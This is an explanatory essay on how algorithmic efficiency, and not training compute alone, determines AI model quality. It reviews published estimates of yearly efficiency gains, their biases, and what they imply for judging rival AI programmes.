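# Algorithmic efficiency as the largest unknown between training compute and model quality

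## Why training compute alone does not reveal how good a model is

The quality of a trained AI model depends on the amount of computation used to train it and on algorithmic efficiency, which covers everything else, including the model's architecture (the structure of the network), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training), the data, and the recipe for combining them. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and produce models of very different quality. A government or company judging a competitor's AI programme can often estimate the computation fairly well, but it has much weaker evidence about the recipe.

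### Training compute and the scaling law

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed the network text in small pieces called tokens, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the usual kind of language model, C is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation, which comes from earlier work. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

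*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes how authorities in the US and the EU used thresholds of training compute to pick out models for scrutiny, and defends the practice on the ground that compute correlates with capabilities and risks. Definitions of training compute differ, however. Developers now train models in two stages. Pre-training is the first large pass over text, and post-training includes reinforcement learning on tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, counts both stages but leaves out side uses, such as running another model to write training text (*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*). The EU's AI Act includes the compute used to write training text.

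The usual measure of error during training is the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss falls with training compute along a regular curve. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that curve, and a simple version is

L = L₀ + k / C^b

Here L is the loss, L₀ is the part that no amount of compute removes, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. The second term is the reducible loss. The exponent b is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 from experiments with small models and cites an earlier result of 0.154 with different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. At 0.093, ten times more compute lowers the reducible loss by about 19 per cent.

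Most people judge models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and don't care about loss for its own sake. Scores tend to rise as loss falls, but the relationship doesn't follow a formula as tidy as the one above. A benchmark also stops being informative once models approach full marks. Epoch AI points out that this makes it hard to compare models several generations apart, because the newer model gets nearly full marks on most tests where the older one scored above a trivial level.

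### The efficiency multiplier and effective compute

A better recipe changes the curve, and researchers commonly express the improvement as the compute it saves. Ho and colleagues call one method two times better than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. This number is the efficiency multiplier, m. If a reference method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, a new method with multiplier m needs only C / m. Researchers call this multiplier the compute-equivalent gain.

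Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

E = m × C

Effective compute is the amount of training compute that the reference method would need to produce an equally good model. A developer that spends 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 3 gets a model as good as one trained with the reference method on 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The table shows how a multiplier of 3 affects reducible loss along the curve. It uses the exponent of 0.093 and sets the reference method's reducible loss to 100 at 10^24 FLOP. The figures are illustrative because the exponent comes from far smaller models.

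| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, reference method | Reducible loss, method with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 90 | 82 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 82 | 74 |

Each value in the right-hand column except the last reappears one row down in the middle column. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the whole curve has moved left by a factor of three, or about half an order of magnitude. The vertical change looks small, at a tenth of the reducible loss. A small error in the loss therefore produces a large error when estimating the multiplier m from performance. With an exponent of 0.093, a 5 per cent error in the reducible loss becomes an error of about 70 per cent in m; with 0.154, it becomes roughly 37 per cent.

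According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval: four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. At fivefold growth, a multiplier of 3 is equivalent to about eight months of growth in training compute, and a multiplier of 10 to about seventeen months.

A single number for m is accurate only if the two curves are parallel, so that the saving is the same everywhere, and often they are not. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and treat the multiplier as the value of that function at one chosen point. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical case of an innovation that saves a factor of two in a small model and a factor of ten in a very large one. The saving also depends on the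 choice of test and the level of performance on it. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes a result from image recognition in which the time for compute requirements to halve differed by an order of magnitude depending on the performance level that researchers picked. The post also notes that the extra compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance may differ from the compute 2024 methods save in matching 2020 performance, though people often treat the two as one figure.

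*GATE* accepts these limits and keeps the concept, partly because major AI companies use it in their own planning. This seems right for comparing programmes, provided that any value of m comes with its reference method, test and scale.

### One case: gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and the open model gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Outsiders estimate that the two took about the same compute to train. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI mentions only "trillions of tokens", which is too vague for that formula. But it reports that the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times less, or about 210,000 hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common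 in training. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of that, a typical rate, the total is also about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

gpt-oss-20b nevertheless scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI uses this gap to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improved. In outline, he starts with the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models, and from it estimates how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the new score. He then divides that amount by the compute actually used and converts the ratio to an annual rate over the time between the releases, which gives an improvement of two to five times a year.

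If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, the multiplier after five years is 32, but if it grows fivefold every year, the multiplier is more than 3,000. So even when both models are public and the compute is fairly well known, the multiplier is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred.

In the abstract of its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI describes training by large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP leaves out the compute used to build that stronger model, which accounts for some of the apparent efficiency. A developer with no stronger model to learn from could not get the same result with the same compute, and as Ho notes, distillation does not by itself lift a developer above the best capabilities it already has. The newer model also reasons at length before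 it answers, which uses compute at the time of the question and none in training. The case shows that equal training compute can produce very unequal models, but it is poor evidence for the efficiency of a rival trying to build the most capable model in the world.

Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet it performed better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI achieved this by concentrating on post-training, where new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly ten times less pre-training. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore put them in the wrong order for those tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also find, in the second *International AI Safety Report*, that gains come increasingly from post-training,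 though more compute in initial training still helps.

### Rate, spread and hidden lead

Discussions of algorithmic efficiency tend to run together several quantities that all take the form of a multiplier.

The yearly rate of improvement measures how much less compute the field needs this year than last year to get the same result. In most published estimates, it needs several times less, with wide error bars. The spread between developers measures how much organisations differ in efficiency at one moment. For instance, two companies might finish training in the same month with equal compute but unequal results. The hidden lead compares one developer's unpublished methods with the public frontier, which is the most efficient recipe anyone could assemble from published work and open models.

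Developers can differ widely in algorithmic efficiency without any of them having a large hidden lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But DeepSeek published its models and described its methods, so less efficient companies could soon use any methods that had given it an advantage. Efficiency can also differ because a weak developer fails to use what is freely available.

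A fast yearly rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency does not establish that anyone is ahead. If the field improves by a factor of r each year and a secret programme is t months ahead, the programme is r^(t/12) times as efficient as the field. With r = 3, a six-month lead makes it 1.7 times as efficient, and a one-year lead makes it 3 times as efficient. With r = 10, the same leads make it 3.2 and 10 times as efficient. An analyst who hears that efficiency improves threefold a year and concludes that a rival may be three times as efficient has assumed a lead of exactly one year.

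This problem affects professional estimates too. Ho acknowledges that one of his statistical models treated all developers as equally efficient at any given date. He now calls this clearly false and says the error could have considerably distorted the estimate of the yearly rate.

### What an outsider can observe

Training compute leaves physical traces. Chip purchases show up in sales figures, the chips need buildings and grid connections, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. Epoch AI can therefore identify the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and estimate its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. That capacity sets a ceiling on training compute. If every chip at such a site worked on one model for 100 days, at the same 40 per cent of peak speed as before, the total would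 be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run in its summary of key findings.

The real figure for any one model will usually be lower, because the same chips also run experiments and serve customers. Hardware therefore gives only an upper limit, and the split between uses is a guess. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, on Epoch's reading of press reports.

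A training recipe has no comparable footprint. It consists of code, settings, selected data and the knowledge of the people who put them together, and it fits on ordinary storage. A data centre running an excellent recipe can draw the same power as one running a mediocre recipe, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from satellite images or customs records. A better recipe can even make a programme look smaller, because it needs fewer chips to reach a given capability. Outsiders learn about recipes mainly when developers publish them, when staff move or talk, and when a released model performs better than expected for its compute.

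Take the public frontier as the reference method. A rival has m = 1 if it uses only public methods and uses them well, m below 1 if it falls short of them, and m above 1 if it has a hidden lead. The problem is to find the range of m consistent with the evidence about that rival. For a released model, an outsider can estimate m by using the model's performance to read E off the reference curve, then dividing by an estimate of C. A secret programme offers no performance to measure, so any bound on m has to come from indirect evidence. The width of the range matters because uncertainties in C and m multiply. If an analyst knows a rival's training compute to within a factor of two either way, and can say only that m lies between 1 and 10, effective compute spans a factor of 40. Uncertainty about training compute contributes a factor of 4, and uncertainty about m contributes a factor of 10.

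## How fast efficiency improves, estimated from published models

To turn a lead in months into an efficiency multiplier, an analyst needs to know how fast training recipes improve. Central estimates range from about 2.5x to 60x per year. Most are observational, meaning that researchers infer the rate from the training compute, dates and scores of existing models. Some studies fit one formula to all the models, while others pick a fixed score and track how the least compute needed to reach it changes over time.

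### A scaling law with a time term

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers. For 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had everything the analysis required: a publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the loss on a standard collection of text. They began with a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

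L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

L₀ has the same meaning as before, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better recipes make every parameter and every token count for more, at a steady rate. After Y years, a model with N parameters performs like an older model with N × e^(g_N × Y) parameters, and the same holds for data:

L = L₀ + A / (N × e^(g_N × Y))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D × Y))^β

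The new constants g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

A computer searches for the constants that best reproduce the 231 losses. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula. They tested each by leaving out one model, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing model's loss. Their preferred variant drops L₀, which could not be estimated reliably from the data, and gives a halving time of 8.4 months. The combined growth rate is then 0.99 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, usually rounded to three.

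The preprint gives a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, which its abstract rounds to 5 to 14. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, keeps the central figure of about 8 months but is far less certain, with a wider interval of 2 to 22 months at a lower confidence level of 90 per cent. As yearly factors, the preprint's range is 1.8 to 6.3 and the conference version's is 1.5 to 64. The factor of 64 comes from the two-month halving time, which means six halvings a year.

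Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, explains in the notes to his 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the wider interval comes from updated data. He adds that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code that had little effect on the numbers. Ho labels the range of 1.5 to 64 as a 95 per cent interval in his table, but the conference abstract gives 90 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the narrower interval.

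The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten variants that predicted best, the median halving time was 7.8 months, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 256 to 1.6 times a year. Variants in which the exponents α and β change over time predicted nearly as well as the preferred one, so it is unclear from these data whether recipes improve at the same rate at all scales. Retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they do not.

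Developers increased training compute in the same years that they improved their training recipes. Epoch AI lists this among the study's limitations because it makes the two contributions hard to separate. If almost every newer model is also larger, a formula that attributes most of the improvement to size can fit the data about as well as one that attributes more of it to publication date.

Extrapolating the fitted rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a total compute saving of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues warn against taking this literally, since they found no saving of even 10,000 times in their data. They also note that training compute grew about a millionfold over those years, so by their estimate it contributed more than efficiency did. Their figures cover only pre-training and stop in 2023, before developers began releasing models trained to reason at length.

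### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, studied models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten widely used benchmarks.

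For each of a series of index scores, Scher listed the models that had reached it and kept only those that had used less training compute than every earlier release on the list. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. For example, if the first model to reach a score used 10^25 FLOP and a model released six months later used 2 × 10^24, the requirement fell fivefold in half a year, or 25-fold per year.

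The median of Scher's slopes is 16 times a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. An average weighted by his own judgement gives about 60 times a year, or a halving every two months. His overall forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

The estimated fall in training compute differs between lines: it is about 30,000-fold a year at an index score of 45, but about 2-fold at 50. Each line uses at most eight models, and the one at 50 uses only two. Short gaps between releases distort the estimates further. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Anson Ho notes that GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a trend, a fivefold fall in one month compounds to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold a year, but it reflects a difference between two companies in the summer of 2025.

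One critic of Scher's analysis argued that two models drove the result, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both have a reputation for making up for inefficient recipes with a great deal of compute. If the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently, the trend line for that score falls steeply once an ordinary developer matches it. Scher replied that the slopes were also steep, between 16 and 26 times a year, at index scores of 30, 35 and 40, where neither model played a part. When he reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16.

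The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong and agreed that a factor of three per year is too low for this kind of progress. The reply is convincing about those two models, and it makes the median the better figure to quote. But removing two models still changed the weighted average by a quarter. The data also leave out closed models that lack good compute estimates. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the trend line for that level would start lower and fall less steeply.

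### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Few benchmarks stay informative for more than a year or two, which is too short a time to measure a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They gave each model a capability K and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a, and assumed that

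predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (K − d)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer adjusts all the capability and difficulty values together until the predicted scores come close to 1,324 actual scores. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models link the tests. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the most capable models have gained about 0.55 a year.

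The next step relates capability to training compute C:

K = s × ln C + q

The slope s measures how much capability increases with compute, and q measures the quality of the recipe. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δq / s). Estimating s requires groups of models that share a recipe but differ in compute. Three groups had enough data, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Their average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

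That figure depends heavily on s. It is 4 times a year using the Llama 2 models and 20 times using the Llama 3.1 models, with a range of 1 to 50 across the three families. If added compute appears to raise capability less, the formula attributes more of the observed gains to better recipes. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

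They also estimated s from every model with a known compute figure, regardless of recipe, and got a slope of 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7 times a year. They expected the lower number, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the fit attributes to compute some of the gains from better recipes. Following the models with the best recipes at each date (the highest q) instead of the most capable models raised the main estimate from 6 to 9 times a year. As a check, which they consider unreliable, they applied a method much like Scher's to narrow bands of capability and got a median of 10 times a year, with individual bands ranging from 2 to 400.

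### Prices, a best guess and a pooled estimate

The price of using a model provides separate evidence. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models through benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how the price of a given score changed over time, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For the better models, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

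Part of that fall in price comes from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their price near the cost of the hardware. The researchers then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3 times per year from better algorithms.

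This figure concerns inference, which means running a finished model, so it can't be used directly as a measure of training efficiency. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which uses more training compute but makes the model cheaper to run. The price then falls even though the developer has become no better at turning training compute into performance. The rate of decline also varies widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7 per year for the lowest.

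Anson Ho weighs most of this evidence in his 2026 essay, and his best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He means it to cover all training compute, including post-training, for which little public data exists. He believes progress is fast because several methods, with different faults, each point to a rate of several times a year. But GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year the newer recipe would be about a million times more efficient, which he finds hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. He thinks better data may account for much of the difference.

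Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a lower figure, which he needed for an economic model of AI research. He averaged four estimates and got 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or 2.5 times a year, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 7.5. He gave half the weight to the inference-price result, because his model concerns the cost of running AI researchers. He split the other half equally among the halving time of 8.4 months, a similar estimate for image recognition, and the part of the gains in the retraining experiments that does not depend on scale. That last component is only 0.09 a year on the same scale. Leaving it out and rescaling the other weights would raise the average to about 3 times a year. Tadepalli used neither Scher's estimate nor the Rosetta Stone paper's, so his range does not reflect the full disagreement.

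| Source | What it measures | Central estimate (times a year) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Pre-training compute needed for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | The same | About 3 | 1.5–64 (90%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute needed for a fixed capability, most capable models, distilled models excluded | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
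| Scher | Least training compute that reaches a fixed index score, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) | 2–200 (80%, around his forecast of 20) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Personal judgement, all training compute including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open-weight models at a fixed score, net of hardware, 2024–2025 | 3 | 1.5–6.8 (90%, GPQA Diamond) |
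| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates, half of it from inference prices | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (95%) |

The rows estimate different quantities, so their average would have no clear meaning. They also overlap, since Tadepalli's average includes two of the other rows and Anson Ho's judgement draws on several of them.

The choice of estimate has large consequences for policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that efficiency triples each year, and gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the same model would take 100 chips after two years, and if it improved 60-fold, about three.

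### When better developers use more compute, or less

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows why the formula with a time term can overestimate or underestimate algorithmic progress when developers differ in efficiency. Developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing in smaller experiments how good their methods are. If that choice depends on the quality of the methods, the formula mixes the effect of compute and data with the effect of better methods.

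To see the direction of the error, suppose two developers each release one model a year. Each doubles its efficiency and quadruples its compute from the first year to the second, so the true rate of efficiency improvement is 2 times a year. The better developer is always twice as efficient as the weaker one. A model's score rises by one point for each doubling of effective compute. An analyst sees each model's year, compute and score, but not its efficiency multiplier.

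| Case | Developer | Year | Compute | Multiplier (hidden) | Effective compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better developer uses more compute | Weaker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Better | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| | Weaker | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| | Better | 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 6 |
| Better developer uses less compute | Weaker | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| | Better | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | Weaker | 2 | 16 | 2 | 32 | 5 |
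| | Better | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

When the better developer uses more compute, the analyst finds a model with 4 units of compute in each year, and both models score 3. The formula attributes the entire rise in scores to compute and gives a rate of 1, which would mean no progress.

When the better developer uses less compute, the models with 4 units score 2 in the first year and 4 in the second. Within either year, quadrupling the compute seems to add only one point, because the developer with more compute has the worse recipe. The two-point gain between years therefore looks equivalent to quadrupling the compute twice, and the formula gives a rate of 16 times a year. In both cases the formula fits all four models perfectly, so the analyst sees no sign of a problem in the fit.

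Whitfill gives reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation between dataset size and hidden quality. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better methods can beat its competitors without spending as much, and may see no reason to scale up further. He ran simulations using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the study by Ho and colleagues and a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The formula's estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. He cautions that these results depend on how much hidden variation he assumed.

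One clue suggests that the estimated rate is too high. In controlled experiments, where the method stays the same and only the scale changes, the exponent β for data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because β is in the denominator of the estimated rate, Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the study overstates the growth rate by a factor of about nine. If the entire estimated rate were overstated by this much, the compute requirement would halve about every six years, and efficiency would improve by only 12 per cent a year.

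Anson Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal of his own paper. But Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. A rate of 12 per cent a year is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. It would multiply efficiency by less than 2 over the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which seems far too small for the difference between those models, even allowing for distillation. The critique gives good reason to distrust the narrow intervals, but weaker reason to believe that progress is slow.

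According to Whitfill, the same problem affects nearly every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from observational data. Fitting lines at a fixed score does not avoid it, as the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 shows. Experiments can avoid it, because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets.

### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Scher cautions that his figures describe catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. A frontier developer instead cares about how much more capability a better training recipe will get from its compute, beyond the level any model has reached.

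Catch-up progress is comparatively easy to measure because it requires only dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring progress at the frontier requires estimating how well last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute. Researchers usually do this by training a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolating from their results.

Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier. A follower can distil the leader's model, knows that the goal is reachable, and may know roughly how the leader got there. The first developer to reach a new level also often uses more compute than necessary, so part of the follower's saving comes from removing waste. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a follower matches it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 times less. If learning from the leader's outputs accounts for a factor of 4, only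 the remaining factor of 5 could help the leader with its next model.

Measurement problems raise the catch-up figures further. Newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind and to have had the test questions in their training data. Many also reason at length before answering, which shifts compute from training to use, and Scher's method counts that shift as a saving.

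However, Scher suggests that extra compute may bring diminishing returns at the frontier, which would make better methods matter more there. The leading companies also publish little about their training compute, so observational studies are least accurate for the developers whose progress matters most.

A developer that is behind can improve at the catch-up rate only until it draws level with the leaders. The frontier rate is therefore the right one to use for a secret programme thought to be ahead of everyone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the closest observational estimate of that rate, 6 times a year, because it follows the most capable models and leaves out those known to be distilled. At that rate, a six-month lead gives a multiplier of about 2.4. Using 60 times a year instead would raise the multiplier to 7.7.

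## What retraining experiments show about the source of the gains

Researchers can measure efficiency directly by training models with old and new methods under the same conditions, which avoids the bias that Whitfill describes. In the fullest such study, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that could account for the roughly 22,000-fold saving implied by Ho and colleagues' formula. They cut their own total by about half in a November 2026 revision, but other writers, including Anson Ho in his Epoch AI essay, quote the November 2025 version.

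### Removing one component at a time

The first experiments used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture of almost all current language models and can draw directly on every earlier token in the text when it processes a new one. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one modern component at a time with an older equivalent and retrained the model on the same collection of web pages. For each variant they tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

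| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute saving (times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of signals inside the network | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several older schedules | Cosine decay | Under 1.05 |

Next they reverted everything in the table except the optimiser together, which gave something close to the 2017 Transformer. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it displaced. Multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. They attribute these gaps to old components working worse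 inside a modern network than in their original setting, so that swapping components one at a time exaggerates what each new one contributes.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. The figure of 1.33 comes from lines fitted through many training runs. When the researchers compared individual runs instead, the gain was 2.7 times, much nearer to the prediction.

An analyst who multiplies the compute savings reported in separate papers will probably overestimate a rival's efficiency multiplier. The rival can avoid this mistake by testing each new method on top of those it already uses, because savings measured this way do multiply.

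Some inventions are hard to test in small models, so the researchers took estimates from other papers. The most important of these inventions is mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. They estimate that it reduces the compute needed by at most a factor of 2. Even with these estimates included, the total reduction at small scale is less than a factor of 100.

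### Gains that grow with compute

In the second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues varied the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what came before. The exponent b was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute grows, and the gap widens. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a harder target. The exponent was already 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer, so the refinements since then have changed it little, and changing the optimiser also made little difference.

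Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value depends on scale, a correction to how compute is divided between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, concluding that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of the correction from the published scaling laws, without training new models. By their formula, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP but about 7 at 10^23.

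The total saving relative to the LSTM, extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, is 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of it. The remaining factor of about 2.7 matches the refinements since 2017 (1.33) multiplied by mixture of experts (2). The 2025 version had a total of 6,930 times for the same period and 21,400 times by 2025, with a similar share for the two large changes. The current total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, which the researchers did not test, could explain some of the difference.

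If this account is right, much of the progress measured in observational studies came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, the method of Ho and colleagues would still have shown a tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025.

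One reader of his post objected that the data include models trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute, so the formula should find no progress if later models are no better than earlier ones of the same size. The objection is sound in principle, but the reader acknowledged that compute and release date rose together in that dataset.

### Why the multiplier needs a scale and a reference

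In the terms of Gundlach and colleagues, a new method needs only C / f(C) to match an old one that uses compute C. If the new method has a larger exponent, and the irreducible loss is the same for both, f grows as a power of compute:

f(C) = (C / C₀)^(1 − b_old / b_new)

C₀ is the compute at which the two methods perform equally. The LSTM and Transformer exponents give a power of 0.28, so f grows by a factor of 1.9 each time C grows tenfold.

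In this definition C is the compute that the old method needs, whereas an outsider estimates S, the compute that a rival actually spends on the new one. The same relation in terms of S is

m(S) = (S / C₀)^(b_new / b_old − 1)

The power is now 0.39, and the multiplier grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the rival's compute. Suppose a rival secretly has an architecture that performs as well as the Transformer at 10^22 FLOP, and whose exponent exceeds the Transformer's by the same ratio as the Transformer's exceeds the LSTM's. The table compares this architecture with an ordinary refinement that has a multiplier of 1.3 at every scale.

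| Rival's training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier, ordinary refinement | Multiplier, secret architecture | Effective compute, secret architecture (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.3 | 1 | 10^22 |
| 10^23 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 1.3 | 15 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 | 1.3 | 36 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The secret architecture gives a multiplier of 2.4 on a cluster that can perform 10^23 FLOP and 36 on one that can perform 10^26. The crossing point of 10^22 is arbitrary, and a lower one would raise every multiplier in that column. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross near 10^13 FLOP if extended back that far, so the Transformer was ahead at any practical scale.

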